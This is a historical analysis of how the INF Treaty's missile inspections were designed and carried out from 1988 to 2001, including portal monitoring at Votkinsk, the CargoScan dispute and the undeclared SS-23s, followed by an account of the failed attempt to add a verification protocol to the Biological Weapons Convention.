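Caspar Weinberger, the American defence secretary, wanted to keep some missiles with conventional warheads, but Reagan overruled him. The exception would have required inspectors to tell conventional missiles from nuclear ones that might look the same.

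The two sides could still dispute a missile's range. The Soviet Union said its SS-23 flew only 400 kilometres, which would have put it below the treaty's lower limit. Negotiators settled this by listing the SS-23 by name among the missiles to destroy. The treaty defined a new ballistic missile's range as the greatest distance to which its owner had tested it, and a new cruise missile's range as the distance its standard design could fly before running out of fuel. An outsider might have to estimate the cruise missile's range without ever seeing it fly that far.

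### The data exchange

Inspectors needed a list to check against, so the treaty required a data exchange, in which each party formally declares what it holds and where. The two governments gave each other figures as of 1 November 1987 for all treaty-limited items, the objects that the treaty banned or required them to declare. They updated the figures when the treaty entered into force and every six months after that.

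The lists were detailed. The entry for an SS-20 base at Postavy, in what is now Belarus, gives its coordinates to the second and records nine missiles and nine launchers. Other entries give the dimensions of each missile type, and site diagrams mark the boundaries within which inspectors could work. The Soviet Union declared 130 sites and the United States 31, according to an official history in the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Treaty Mission*. The two sides had to correct errors before the treaty took effect, including the American total for intermediate-range missiles, which rose from 689 to 695.

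### Five kinds of inspection

| Inspection | What inspectors checked | When | Largest team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The numbers declared for each base and support site | 30 to 90 days after entry into force | 10 |
| Elimination | The destruction of missiles, launchers and equipment | Throughout the elimination period | 20 |
| Close-out | That treaty-related activity at a site had ended | Within 60 days of the scheduled closure | 10 |
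| Short-notice | That declared or former sites held no undeclared items | For 13 years, within an annual quota | 10 |
| Portal monitoring | What left one missile plant on each side | Continuously, for up to 13 years | 30 |

At elimination sites, inspectors watched workers follow a separate procedure for each type of missile. For an SS-23, for instance, workers had to blow up or burn the missile, then cut up its launching mechanism and saw at least 85 centimetres off the body of the launch vehicle. Before destroying a missile, its owner could remove the nuclear warhead device and the guidance equipment, so the treaty did not require either side to destroy any warheads.

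Short-notice inspections were visits to declared or formerly declared sites, made within hours of an announcement. Each side could make 20 a year in the first three years, 15 a year in the next five and 10 a year in the last five, or 185 in all. An American visit to the Soviet Union would proceed as follows:

1. The United States announced the team at least 16 hours before it landed, without saying which site it would inspect.
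2. The team leader named the site between four and 24 hours after the scheduled landing.
3. Within an hour, Soviet officials had to stop anyone removing treaty-limited items from the site. They had nine hours to deliver the team there.
4. The team could guard the exits, search vehicles and inspect the site for 24 hours, or up to 32 if the escorts agreed.
5. Both sides signed a factual report, which recorded any question they had been unable to resolve.

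Soviet officials would therefore have at least 20 hours' warning of an inspection, but at most an hour to clear the chosen site after learning which one it was. They could try to clear every suspicious site in advance, but satellites might see the traffic.

The quota let American inspectors visit only a small share of Soviet sites each year. If they had chosen at random among all 130 declared sites, each would have had about a 15% chance of a visit per year at first, and 8% by the end. For the 31 American sites, the chances were 65% and 32%. These are rough estimates, because missile plants and some other sites were outside the quota.

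To protect unrelated secrets, the treaty let inspectors look inside only buildings, vehicles and containers large enough to hold a treaty-limited item. One of the smallest such items on Soviet territory was the first stage of the SS-12 missile, which was 4.38 metres long. Inspectors could bring cameras but could not take pictures themselves. When they wanted a picture, a Soviet escort took it with the team's instant camera, and each side kept a print.

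Under an arrangement called portal monitoring, inspectors permanently watched what left a missile plant at Votkinsk, in the Urals region, without going inside. The plant had assembled SS-20s, which the treaty banned, and was now assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. One stage of the SS-25 looked like a stage of the SS-20, so without this monitoring a banned missile might have left the plant disguised as a legal one.

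All large vehicles had to leave Votkinsk through a single gate with one road and one railway line. Soviet staff declared any shipment big and heavy enough to contain an SS-20 or its longest stage. American inspectors could weigh and measure vehicles and image the contents of missile canisters. They could also open canisters eight times a year. Soviet inspectors received the same rights at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II.

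### Satellites and disputes

Inspections supplemented national technical means, the satellites and other sensors that each side used to monitor the other. The treaty prohibited each side from interfering with the other's satellites and sensors or hiding things from them, although missile crews could still use their normal shelters. The American proposal in March would also have barred the Soviet Union from encoding the data that missiles transmit in flight. Such a rule was less necessary in the final treaty because it banned test flights.

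A further provision let satellites check what some shelters held. On request, a government had six hours to open the roofs of all launcher shelters at a chosen base and display the missiles outside, where they had to stay until 12 hours after the request. This applied only to bases for road-mobile missiles with ranges above 5,500 kilometres, which the treaty did not ban but which could have been used to hide SS-20s. Each side could make six requests a year, and the right lapsed after three years at the latest.

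The treaty created the Special Verification Commission to handle disputes. The two governments would meet there whenever either asked, to resolve questions about compliance and agree on improvements to the procedures. This was more than the BWC provided, since a complainant knew where to go and the other side had agreed to meet. But the commission had no independent members, and it could settle a dispute only if both governments agreed. A party convinced of a breach that the other denied could withdraw from the treaty on six months' notice, but the text specified no lesser penalty.

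### What the design left out

American inspectors had no right to visit a site that the Soviet Union had never declared. If a satellite photographed a suspicious warehouse at such a site, the United States could raise it in the commission but could not send a team. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1988) defended this omission. It argued that, because the treaty banned test flights and training and required the removal of support equipment, challenge inspections would add little confidence and could create a false sense of security. Nitze had made a similar argument about hidden missiles. That argument applies less well to a small number of missiles kept for political pressure, or to a government willing to use weapons it has not tested recently.

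Inspectors also could not enter missile plants, though they could monitor the gates at Votkinsk and Magna. They could visit declared launcher plants, but had to rely on intelligence to learn whether another factory was building banned missiles.

Ship-launched missiles stayed legal, so a government could keep making a cruise missile for its navy that closely resembled a banned one. It could even test that missile from a fixed launcher on land, if the launcher was used only for tests and looked different from those for ground-launched missiles. Proving a breach could therefore depend on showing how the government meant to launch the missile.

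Finally, although the ban was permanent, inspections would end on 1 June 2001, 13 years after the treaty entered into force. After that, each government would depend on its own intelligence, the regular data updates and the commission.

### What inspectors could add to satellites

In 1983, Baker and colleagues considered how inspectors could help verify an American proposal to freeze the number of Soviet SS-12 and SS-23 missiles, which was separate from the treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev later signed. They concluded that inspection could support satellites but not replace them. Inspectors can look under roofs and work in cloudy weather, but they see only a few places for a short time, and only with the host's cooperation.

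They expected inspectors to be most useful in clearing up ambiguous satellite images, which might otherwise lead to unfounded accusations. The possibility of a visit would also make cheating harder to plan. They were much less confident that inspectors would catch a deliberate violation, because a government with an illegal missile at a declared site would delay the visit until it had moved the missile, blaming the weather or a washed-out bridge if necessary. Inspectors were more likely to find clerical mistakes or unauthorised acts by junior officers.

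The study distinguished three cases: extra missiles at declared bases, missiles hidden nearby and brought in for repairs, and a separate force at secret sites. Inspections limited to declared bases could find a secret force only by chance, if at all, so satellites and other intelligence would have to find it. The host country might also stage suspicious activity to make the other side waste its quota of inspections. The study recommended frequent routine visits from the start so that requests for inspections would not look like accusations.

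The signed treaty reduced some of these difficulties. Because it banned the missiles completely, finding one SS-23 was enough to establish a violation, whereas under a freeze inspectors would also have needed to know whether it exceeded the permitted total. The rule against moving missiles after the inspectors named a site also left less time for the delays that the study warned of. Neither change helped inspectors reach a missile at an undeclared site.

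## 1988–2001: What INF inspectors did and found

Inspections under the INF Treaty began on 1 July 1988 and ended on 31 May 2001. Inspectors from both sides watched every declared missile being destroyed, and at the sites they could visit they found only small breaches. The one large surprise, a stock of banned missiles in Eastern Europe, became known only after the communist governments there had fallen.

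### Setting up the inspections

The United States had no organisation that could carry out inspections on this scale, so in January 1988 Reagan ordered the Defense Department to set up the On-Site Inspection Agency, which would send American teams abroad and escort Soviet teams at American sites. Its first director, Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, spoke Russian and had served as a military attaché in Moscow. Early estimates were that the work would need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year (Harahan, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, 2019).

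The agency started with 40 staff in February and had 241 at the end of 1990 (Willford 1997, *A Brief History of the On-Site Inspection Agency*). A year later it had 517, but it had hired the newcomers mainly for other treaties, so the 1990 figure is the better guide to how many staff the INF Treaty required.

Inspectors first checked the data exchange. In July and August 1988 American teams carried out about two inspections a day at the declared Soviet sites, while Soviet teams visited the 31 American ones. Together they counted 7,681 treaty-limited items, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A special American team also measured and weighed one randomly chosen missile of each Soviet type, along with its launcher and other equipment. Later teams used these measurements to recognise banned missiles instead of relying on dimensions supplied by the Soviet Union.

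Soviet officials at first refused to take an SS-20 out of its canister, the sealed tube that held it until launch. They said the missile became unstable outside the canister. According to Lajoie, in *The INF Treaty*, they eventually removed one and separated its two stages so that American inspectors could measure and weigh them.

### How many inspections and how many missiles

Published counts of the inspections differ, partly because they measure different things. Harahan's chronology lists 133 American inspections in the first two months, while other official sources give 114 to 117. The Soviet Union had declared 133 facilities, but some shared a location, and Lajoie counted 117 locations. A team could cover two facilities in one trip.

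The table's figures by type come from the On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994). The final totals come from a speech the American diplomat Steven Steiner gave in Moscow in May 2001, which appears in International Information Programs' *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001).

| Inspections | By the United States | By the Soviet Union and its successors |
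|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 117 | 34 |
| Elimination | 137 | 109 |
| Close-out | 100 | 27 |
| Short-notice, to June 1994 | 105 | 105 |
| Total, June 1994 | 459 | 275 |
| Total, May 2001 | 540 | 311 |

These totals exclude portal monitoring, which the agency counted separately. The two sets of figures are consistent, since each side could still make 80 short-notice visits after June 1994, and 459 plus 80 is within one of the final American total. The other side's total rose by only 36, so Russia and the other successor states apparently used less than half of their remaining visits.

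A State Department (2001) fact sheet, issued five days before Steiner spoke, lists 851 inspections by the United States and 540 by the other side. Since 540 and 311 add up to 851, the fact sheet seems to give the combined total as the American one by mistake.

The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. The Soviet missiles were 718 SS-12s, 654 SS-20s, 239 SS-23s, 149 SS-4s, 80 cruise missiles that had never entered service and six SS-5s. The Americans destroyed 443 cruise missiles, 234 Pershing IIs and 169 of the older Pershing IAs. Both governments also destroyed launchers and support equipment.

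Press reports from early 1988 gave lower missile totals because they relied on the numbers declared at signing. The governments exchanged corrected lists that May. One correction raised the number of Soviet SS-23s from 200 to 239, according to *The SS-23 Issue* (1990), a statement by Henry Hyde, the senior Republican on the House intelligence committee. Reports from the next three years may also give lower numbers because the missiles were still being destroyed. By the end of May 1989, for instance, inspectors had watched the destruction of 945 Soviet and 324 American missiles.

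Elimination was the easiest part to verify. Inspectors measured each missile, withdrew to a safe distance while its owner destroyed it, and then examined the remains. American crews burned the fuel out of Pershing motors, crushed the casings, and sawed cruise missiles in half. The Soviet Union disposed of 72 SS-20s by launching them. Soviet crews destroyed the last SS-20 on 12 May 1991, less than three weeks before the deadline.

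### Telling a banned missile from a permitted one

Inspectors at Votkinsk had the harder task of determining whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned SS-20 or a permitted SS-25, which had a range of about 10,500 kilometres. The two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railcars. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* describes the differences inspectors could use: the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and the second stage was 2.87 metres long on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25. Inspectors could not detect an SS-20 inside an SS-25 canister by measuring the outside of the canister.

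Most of the American monitors were civilians working for Hughes Technical Services, a contractor, under a few military officers. They patrolled a perimeter of 4.7 kilometres and worked in shifts around the clock. Once all the equipment was running, a missile left the plant as follows:

1. Soviet staff announced that a railcar carrying a missile was about to leave.
2. Sensors in the ground set off an alarm in the American control room. An infrared device measured the outside of the railcar, and a computer compared the result with the size of an SS-20.
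3. Inspectors climbed into the railcar and measured the canister.
4. A cable pulled the railcar through CargoScan, an American X-ray system, which measured the length and diameter of the missile's second stage.
5. Up to eight times a year, the inspectors could choose a canister for Soviet staff to open. They looked in from the front while the missile stayed inside.

For more than a year and a half, inspectors worked without CargoScan. Scott Ritter, an American officer who arrived with the advance team, recalls in *A Nuclear Weapons Treaty Died Today* (Ritter 2019) that they began with little more than clipboards and measuring tapes. The planners had wanted machines to do most of the checking, but the Americans soon gave up on rail scales, which were complicated and hard to maintain. Installing the control room took almost ten months.

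Lajoie explained that even when a canister was open, inspectors looking in from the front had difficulty seeing past the third stage to the second, which they most needed to measure. The United States was therefore negotiating over an instrument that inspectors could insert into the canister to measure the second stage.

The Soviet inspectors at Magna had a simpler job. The plant had stopped making Pershing II motors in 1987, and the United States had no permitted missile that closely resembled a banned one. Washington opened the plant to monitoring for reciprocity. Inspectors looked for any cargo at least as large as a Pershing II's first stage, which was 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across under the initial rules. They had four television cameras, compared with 28 at Votkinsk, and measured vehicles with a striped pole, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inspectors Upbeat After 1st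 Year*.

### Counting warheads without opening the missile

The same disguise was possible at bases where the Soviet Union had replaced SS-20s with SS-25s. Inspectors there could not X-ray every missile, so they relied on a difference in the warheads. The SS-20 carried three and the SS-25 only one.

Warheads emit neutrons, some of which pass through the canister. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how inspectors used these neutrons to check missiles. In the summer of 1989 an American team measured neutrons outside canisters at one SS-20 base and one SS-25 base. Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmark for later inspections. At a converted base, inspectors accepted a missile as a permitted one if its reading was within 50% of the benchmark. Otherwise, Soviet staff had to open the canister.

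A tolerance of 50% is wide, but it is much smaller than the difference between one warhead and three. If all the warheads emitted neutrons at the same rate and were equally far from the detector, three would produce a reading 200% above that for one. The margin allowed for ordinary variation, so that not every odd reading would lead to an accusation.

The test counted warheads and did not identify the missile, so an SS-20 carrying only one warhead might have passed. This may be why the rules also let inspectors pick one canister at random to be opened, whatever the readings were. If one of nine canisters at a base held a banned missile, that opening alone would have had a one-in-nine chance of finding it.

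Satellites provided another check on these bases. In the treaty's first year the United States used all six of its requests to have SS-25s displayed in the open.

### Limiting what inspectors could learn

The SS-25 was one of the most modern Soviet missiles, and the INF Treaty did not limit it, so the Soviet Union was entitled to keep its design secret. But American inspectors still had to examine the missile. Negotiators therefore gave each inspection method a narrow purpose.

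| Method | Question it answered | What it left unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring vehicles and canisters | Could an SS-20 fit inside? | Which missile was inside |
| CargoScan | Did the second stage have an SS-20's dimensions? | Most of the missile's internal design |
| Opening a canister | Was the visible missile an SS-25? | What was in the canisters that stayed closed |
| Neutron readings | Did the missile carry one warhead or three? | How the warheads worked |

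CargoScan came closest to breaking this separation. Its nine-million-electronvolt X-rays could penetrate a loaded railcar, and with different settings the machine might have revealed details of the rocket motor, including the composition of its fuel. The rules allowed it to view only a slice of the missile, but the Soviet Union still demanded extensive test results before letting the Americans use it. American officials privately told the Los Angeles Times that these requests were reasonable.

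The hosts also restricted the inspectors' movements. A nurse who joined the American team at Votkinsk in 1991 wrote that its 30 members lived on about 2.5 acres. They had to ask a day in advance to leave, were often refused, and always went out under escort. By mid-1989 neither side had caught an inspector doing anything illegal, although American officials complained about the cost of protecting secrets from Soviet visitors.

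### What eight openings a year could find

Before CargoScan worked, the random openings were the best protection against a disguised SS-20. A short calculation shows how good they were. Suppose that a share *f* of the canisters leaving Votkinsk contained banned missiles. One random opening would miss them with probability 1 − *f*. For *n* openings to miss them all, each one must miss, so the chance of finding at least one false canister is:

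P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 10% of the canisters were false, eight openings would have a 57% chance (1 − 0.9^8) of exposing the fraud. The chance would rise if the cheating continued for several years.

| Share of false canisters | One year (8 openings) | Two years (16) | Three years (24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 15% | 21% |
| 5% | 34% | 56% | 71% |
| 10% | 57% | 81% | 92% |
| 25% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |

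Sampling was thus likely to expose a large programme of disguised missiles but could easily miss a single one. Even one missile would have violated the treaty, but by Nitze's standard of military significance, missing a few mattered much less than missing a large force. A government planning a covert force also had to consider how much it would lose if inspectors found a disguised missile, and a 57% chance of exposure within a year may be enough to deter it.

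The formula assumes that inspectors choose at random, that the host cannot guess their choice, and that inspectors recognise an SS-20 whenever they see one. The obstructed view of the second stage made this last assumption less certain. The formula also treats each opening as independent, which is only approximately true when the plant ships few missiles. If 40 canisters left in a year and four were false, eight openings would have a 61% chance of finding at least one of the four.

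Timing could weaken the method further. Railcars left one at a time, so inspectors had to decide whether to use an opening on each before they knew what would follow. Once they had used all eight openings, the plant could have shipped false canisters until the next year with no risk of an opening. Inspectors could counter this by keeping one opening in reserve. CargoScan removed the problem because it would examine every missile.

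Lajoie conceded that the Soviet government was unlikely to try this disguise at the one place in the country where 30 Americans were permanently watching. But because they were there, a covert SS-20 force would have required another assembly plant, with its own workers and transport, and American intelligence might have noticed it.

### The CargoScan dispute of March 1990

American technicians installed the last part of CargoScan in January 1990 and declared it ready. In late February, Soviet officials objected to the storage of its magnetic tapes, the procedures for operating it jointly and the safety of its X-rays. The American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, replied that the treaty and an agreement signed in December already authorised its use.

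On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the plant. Inspectors took their usual measurements, and Peterson asked for a scan. The Soviet side refused. Both sides agreed to put the railcar in a building inside the American compound, where inspectors watched it constantly while the two governments discussed the dispute.

It stayed there until the evening of 9 March, when plant officials announced that they were taking it away and would send out more railcars without scans. Peterson protested that this denied the United States its treaty rights. He had the inspectors take photographs and asked the Soviet staff to open the canister, which they did. Two more missiles left that day. Inspectors measured those railcars by hand but could not X-ray them, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

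Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. The two governments sent experts to Votkinsk, where they spent five days reviewing the system with the staff on both sides. They agreed on technical and operating changes that met the Soviet concerns and still let CargoScan make the measurements it was needed for. CargoScan was in operation before the end of March.

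The treaty gave the United States no way to hold the railcars. But the inspectors knew at once that the plant was refusing a scan, and they could document it. They also had another way to check the first missile. The Soviet officials had named specific concerns, which engineers could address by changing the equipment. A refusal without stated reasons would have been harder to resolve, and harder for other governments to tell from an attempt to hide something.

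### Small breaches

An American government report to Congress in March 1993 listed six Soviet violations of the treaty. Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, reproduces them:

- The Soviet Union had moved missiles on their launchers nearly 200 times when the treaty required it to carry them separately.
- Its declared data contained errors, which it corrected in 1988.
- It had moved training launchers without notifying the United States.
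- Two SS-12s were still at the Saryozek base after it should have removed them.
- Crews had briefly parked some SS-20s outside the agreed boundaries of two elimination sites.
- The Votkinsk plant had refused the CargoScan images for about ten days.

Hafemeister, a physicist who had worked on arms control for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, judged that none of these was militarily significant. He attributed most of them to sloppiness and disagreements over procedure. The Soviet Union had itself told the United States about the missile movements, and it changed its practice after discussions in the Special Verification Commission. The list fits the 1983 prediction by the Pentagon's consultants that inspectors would mostly catch mistakes.

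The Soviet Union could have done worse without it appearing on the list, because inspectors could report only what happened where they were allowed to go. Lajoie told an audience after the first year that he knew "with great certitude" what was happening at the declared sites, but he called satellites and other national technical means far more crucial because they covered the whole country.

### Missiles that nobody had declared

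In October 1989 the Soviet Union destroyed the last of its 239 declared SS-23 missiles in front of American inspectors. Four months later East Germany's new government disclosed that it had 24 more. The United States asked the other members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, whether they had any, and more SS-23s turned up in Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria.

Early reports of the total were unreliable. Czechoslovakia said it had 72 missiles that might be SS-23s, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Czechoslovakia Confirms It May Possess Banned SS-23s* (1990). Adding East Germany's missiles would have brought the total to 96. The Senate committee's later account gives 72 for all three countries combined. By that count, almost a quarter of the 311 known SS-23s had been missing from the declarations.

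American inspectors had worked in East Germany and Czechoslovakia in 1988 but could visit only the declared Soviet sites. Satellite images had not revealed the missiles either, although they showed some after the East German announcement. Hyde said American intelligence had "no inkling" of them before then. He pointed out that in 1988 the Pentagon had estimated that the Soviet Union had just over 75 SS-23s, then accepted declarations of 200 and 239. American officials therefore had no reliable count of their own to check the Soviet figures against.

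Hyde, a critic of arms control, used the case to argue that later treaties would be even harder to verify. The facts support his narrower point that the United States might never have learned of the SS-23s without the political changes of 1989.

The Soviet Union argued that the missiles did not break the treaty because it had handed them over before signing and their new owners were not parties. American officials thought the transfer probably did come before signing, but accused Moscow of bad faith for concealing it. In September 1991 the United States also concluded that the Soviet Union had "probably violated" the elimination rules. It had not destroyed certain re-entry vehicles (the parts of a missile that carry a warhead back through the atmosphere) associated with the transferred missiles.

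The American position was also weak, because the United States had refused to include West Germany's Pershing IA missiles in the treaty. According to the Senate committee, American negotiators never asked about similar Soviet arrangements with allies, partly because they did not want to discuss the Pershings. The West German missiles were different, however, in that they were publicly known and Bonn had promised to destroy them.

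The finding had limited consequences. The United States pressed the three countries to destroy their missiles. The German and Czechoslovak governments agreed, while Bulgaria gave conflicting answers. The American administration told the Senate that it would not delay START, a treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons, until the missiles were gone.

Inspection reports also could not prove that the Soviet Union had no secret missile force. The monitors at Votkinsk could observe what left the plant after July 1988 but could not establish how many missiles it had made before then. To rule out a hidden stock, the United States would have needed reliable records of past production or access to any place where missiles might be stored, and it had neither. Nitze's argument about hidden missiles offered some reassurance.

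### Procedures and political will

The inspections worked partly because officials on both sides kept adjusting the rules. The treaty text left many practical matters open, especially at the two plants. Inspectors reported problems to their governments, which took them to the Special Verification Commission. In December 1989 the commission's members signed a long memorandum that covered, among other things, how to measure missiles and patrol fences. They had amended it 16 times by 2001. Each side was both host and inspector, so officers at Votkinsk regularly asked how Americans were treating the Soviet team at Magna.

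These arrangements would have achieved little if the two governments had not wanted them to succeed. Soviet officials could have kept CargoScan out indefinitely, and the United States could only have protested or left the treaty. But both countries were negotiating START and expected to use similar inspections in it, so each had a reason to settle the dispute. In 1985, a Soviet sentry in East Germany shot and killed Major Arthur Nicholson, an American officer under Lajoie's command. Four years later, Lajoie's inspectors were measuring SS-25s by hand. The treaty was part of that change, but an earlier shift in Soviet policy had made the treaty possible.

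The INF Treaty alone cannot show how much the detailed rules and political will each contributed, because both were present during most of its inspections. Sverdlovsk is a partial comparison, since a change of government let foreign scientists in without any inspection procedure, but only after thirteen years. Political will seems to have been necessary for access in both cases. The INF procedures made access quick and routine, and gave the two governments a way to resolve disputes before they endangered the treaty.

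The inspections continued after the breakup of the Soviet Union. Russia, Belarus, Ukraine and Kazakhstan took over the Soviet role, and American teams gained new points of entry in Minsk, Kiev and Almaty. When the inspection period ended at midnight on 31 May 2001, the successor states' monitors left Magna. The Americans stayed at Votkinsk under START, according to the Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed*.

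## 1991–2001: The failed attempt to add inspections to the biological weapons ban

While Meselson's team was reconstructing the Sverdlovsk outbreak, governments were trying to add inspections to the BWC. Britain, the United States and Russia visited one another's laboratories until 1994. The treaty's members also began work on a protocol, an additional agreement that would have created inspections for every country that joined. Those talks collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the text.

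### What visitors saw in Soviet and Russian laboratories

The visits started before the three governments had a written agreement. Britain and the United States confronted Gorbachev with Pasechnik's information in 1990, and he then invited their experts to see Biopreparat sites. David Kelly (2002), a British microbiologist who took part in every visit, describes them in *The Trilateral Agreement*. The two sides first had to negotiate the size of the team, the length of each visit and the choice of sites, which gave the Soviet authorities time to clean up and prepare cover stories.

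| Date | Host | Places visited |
|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | Soviet Union | Chekhov, Obolensk, Koltsovo, Leningrad |
| December 1991 | United States | Dugway, Fort Detrick, Pine Bluff, Swiftwater |
| October 1993 | Russia | Pokrov, Berdsk |
| January 1994 | Russia | Omutninsk, Obolensk |
| February–March 1994 | United States | Vigo, Groton, Plum Island |
| March 1994 | Britain | Liverpool |

At Obolensk in 1991, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories and the chambers for testing airborne germs. Technicians at Koltsovo said they were working on smallpox, but their superiors then denied it. At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, officials said the milling machines were for grinding salt. Alibekov, who had taken part on the Soviet side, later confirmed that his colleagues had deceived the visitors.

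The agreement of September 1992 was meant to set firmer rules for the visits. Russia accepted visits to any non-military biological site at any time, provided the visitors respected commercial secrets. The three governments left military sites to a working group, which was to arrange visits "on a reciprocal basis", according to an American statement reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. Visitors gave about 24 hours' notice and explained what concerned them about the site.

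The parties soon disagreed about what counted as a site. Each round of visits covered four sites, and some Russian plants shared their grounds with other suspicious organisations. Russian officials drew site boundaries by legal ownership, so visitors had to give up a visit elsewhere to enter a neighbouring building with a different owner. The visitors still found large production lines in hardened buildings, test chambers for airborne germs and space for filling weapons at Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk. The safety equipment also exceeded what the current work required.

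Kelly considered this strong confirmation of what Pasechnik had said, but not a "smoking gun". Other BWC members could not judge for themselves, because the three governments had agreed to exchange their findings only in confidence (Hansard, 1994). The procedures also included managed access, meaning inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. Kelly thought managed access had failed in Russia because it depends on a cooperative host, and a host who abuses it creates new suspicions.

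The visits stopped after talks in 1994 turned to the military sites, which Russia never opened. Britain and the United States gave a confidential account of their own past weapons programmes, but Russia's eventual account fell well short of what they expected. Russia had also insisted on return visits, which let it make accusations of its own and draw attention away from its programme. Western leaders also wanted Russian cooperation on other matters. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, wrote to his American counterpart about the process and received no answer.

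### Twenty-one possible measures

In September 1991 the BWC's members asked government experts to examine possible ways to verify the treaty "from a scientific and technical standpoint". The group, known as VEREX, met four times between March 1992 and September 1993 under Tibor Tóth, a Hungarian diplomat. The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993) covers 21 measures. On the group's first list, twelve could be carried out from outside a facility, including declarations, satellite images and the monitoring of scientific publications. The other nine required access to the facility, for example to interview staff, audit records, take samples or install instruments.

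For each measure, one expert described how it worked, what the technology could do and what it would miss. The group then used criteria its members had set to assess how much the measure would reveal, whether it could distinguish prohibited work from permitted work, and whether it could settle a doubt about compliance. They also considered staff, equipment, cost, legal problems and the risks to research and company secrets.

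The experts then looked at five sample combinations of measures. They assumed that a combination would normally have the strengths and weaknesses of its parts, and looked for cases in which the measures did more together than separately. Declarations and visits, for example, could complement each other in this way. A government can falsely declare that a plant makes vaccine, and an inspector who sees large fermenters may not know whether they are suspicious. But an inspector who also has the declaration can ask whether the fermenters suit the stated vaccine output.

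The group concluded that no single measure could reliably distinguish prohibited from permitted activity. Combining some measures could improve the chances of doing so, but could not remove every weakness and might make some worse. Declarations were the measure the experts most often recommended combining with others. They also thought many measures would require agreed lists of agents, which were hard to draw up and which the BWC had deliberately avoided.

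All the participating governments accepted that some of the measures would strengthen the treaty. But the experts did not propose a system, and their summary does not estimate how likely any combination of the measures was to catch a cheat.

### Declarations, visits and investigations

A special conference in 1994 created the Ad Hoc Group, open to all members, to negotiate a legally binding text. It began work in 1995, with Tóth again as chair. Revill and colleagues recount that by early 2001 its draft still had more than 1,000 passages in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On 30 March Tóth issued a 218-page compromise text.

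Under this text, each government would have had to declare the facilities most relevant to the treaty, such as biodefence laboratories, high-containment laboratories, certain production plants and places working with listed agents. Most European countries expected to declare tens of facilities. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001), a defence of the text by three British academics, reports survey figures of 40 for Italy and 50 for the five Nordic countries together.

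A new international organisation would have checked these declarations. It would have chosen some facilities at random for "transparency visits" by up to four people, lasting no more than two days, with a limit of seven a year in any country. If a declaration raised questions, the organisation or another government could ask for an explanation, first in writing and then at a meeting. A clarification visit might follow if the doubts remained.

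Investigations were for suspected breaches. Field investigations would have examined an alleged attack or a suspicious outbreak of disease, and facility investigations a particular laboratory or plant. The academics compared these powers with what the BWC provided by itself:

| Task | The BWC alone | With the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Learning which facilities exist | Yearly reports, often missing or incomplete | Mandatory declarations |
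| Checking what a government has declared | No procedure | Random visits and clarification visits |
| Examining an alleged attack or outbreak | UN investigation, if the country concerned invites it | Field investigation |
| Examining a suspected weapons laboratory | Complaint to the Security Council | Facility investigation |

Random visits would have been rare. Pearson and colleagues assumed 2,500 declared facilities worldwide and calculated that inspectors would visit about 90 of them (3.6%) a year. If every facility were equally likely to be chosen, a given facility would have had a 31% chance (1 − 0.964^10) of at least one visit in ten years. By comparison, the INF Treaty at first let American inspectors visit about 15% of the declared Soviet missile sites every year, and a missile is much easier to recognise than an illegal culture.

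### Why the United States rejected the text

On 25 July 2001, two days into what was to be the final session, the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States would not accept the compromise text "even with changes" and that it also rejected the approach behind it. His main argument in the speech, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), was about the number of facilities that could be relevant to the treaty. The United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, and they opened, closed and moved frequently. Any list would therefore cover an almost random selection of them, and inspectors would visit a random selection of that list. Most visits would be in countries with large biotechnology industries, which Mahley considered the least likely to cheat. He thought that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not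 produce useful, accurate or complete information.

Mahley also feared that detailed declarations about American biodefence, the largest such programme any participant had described, could show an enemy what the country could defend against. But if the text exempted more of this work, a country that was cheating could use the same exemptions to hide a weapons programme.

His third concern was company secrets. A plant's total capacity can reveal how large a market its owner expects, and its equipment layout can reveal how it keeps costs down. The draft allowed a company to restrict what visitors saw, but Mahley argued that doing so could look suspicious. A rival or a hostile government could then make an accusation that the company could disprove only by giving up its secrets.

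The decision was not a complete surprise. An American review had found 37 problems with the draft, according to Whitehair and Brugger's *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, said that the Clinton administration would probably have reached the same conclusion. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated that administration's policy on biological weapons, replied that it would have "embraced" the protocol.

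### What the trial visits tested

Pearson and colleagues answered Mahley's speech paragraph by paragraph. They argued that he had measured the protocol against perfect verification when he should have compared it with the existing treaty, under which governments had to rely on press reports and intelligence. Under the protocol, they said, a country cheating at a declared facility could never rule out being exposed by a visit or an inconsistent declaration. Mahley had also complained that the declarations were incomplete, but they pointed out that American negotiators had themselves obtained cuts in the number of biodefence and production facilities that governments would have to declare.

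But the defenders also wrote that random visits were meant to make declarations more consistent and build confidence, "not to catch out States Parties". This concedes part of Mahley's case. The visits would have been a weak way to expose secret programmes, and the protocol would have had to rely mainly on facility investigations for that.

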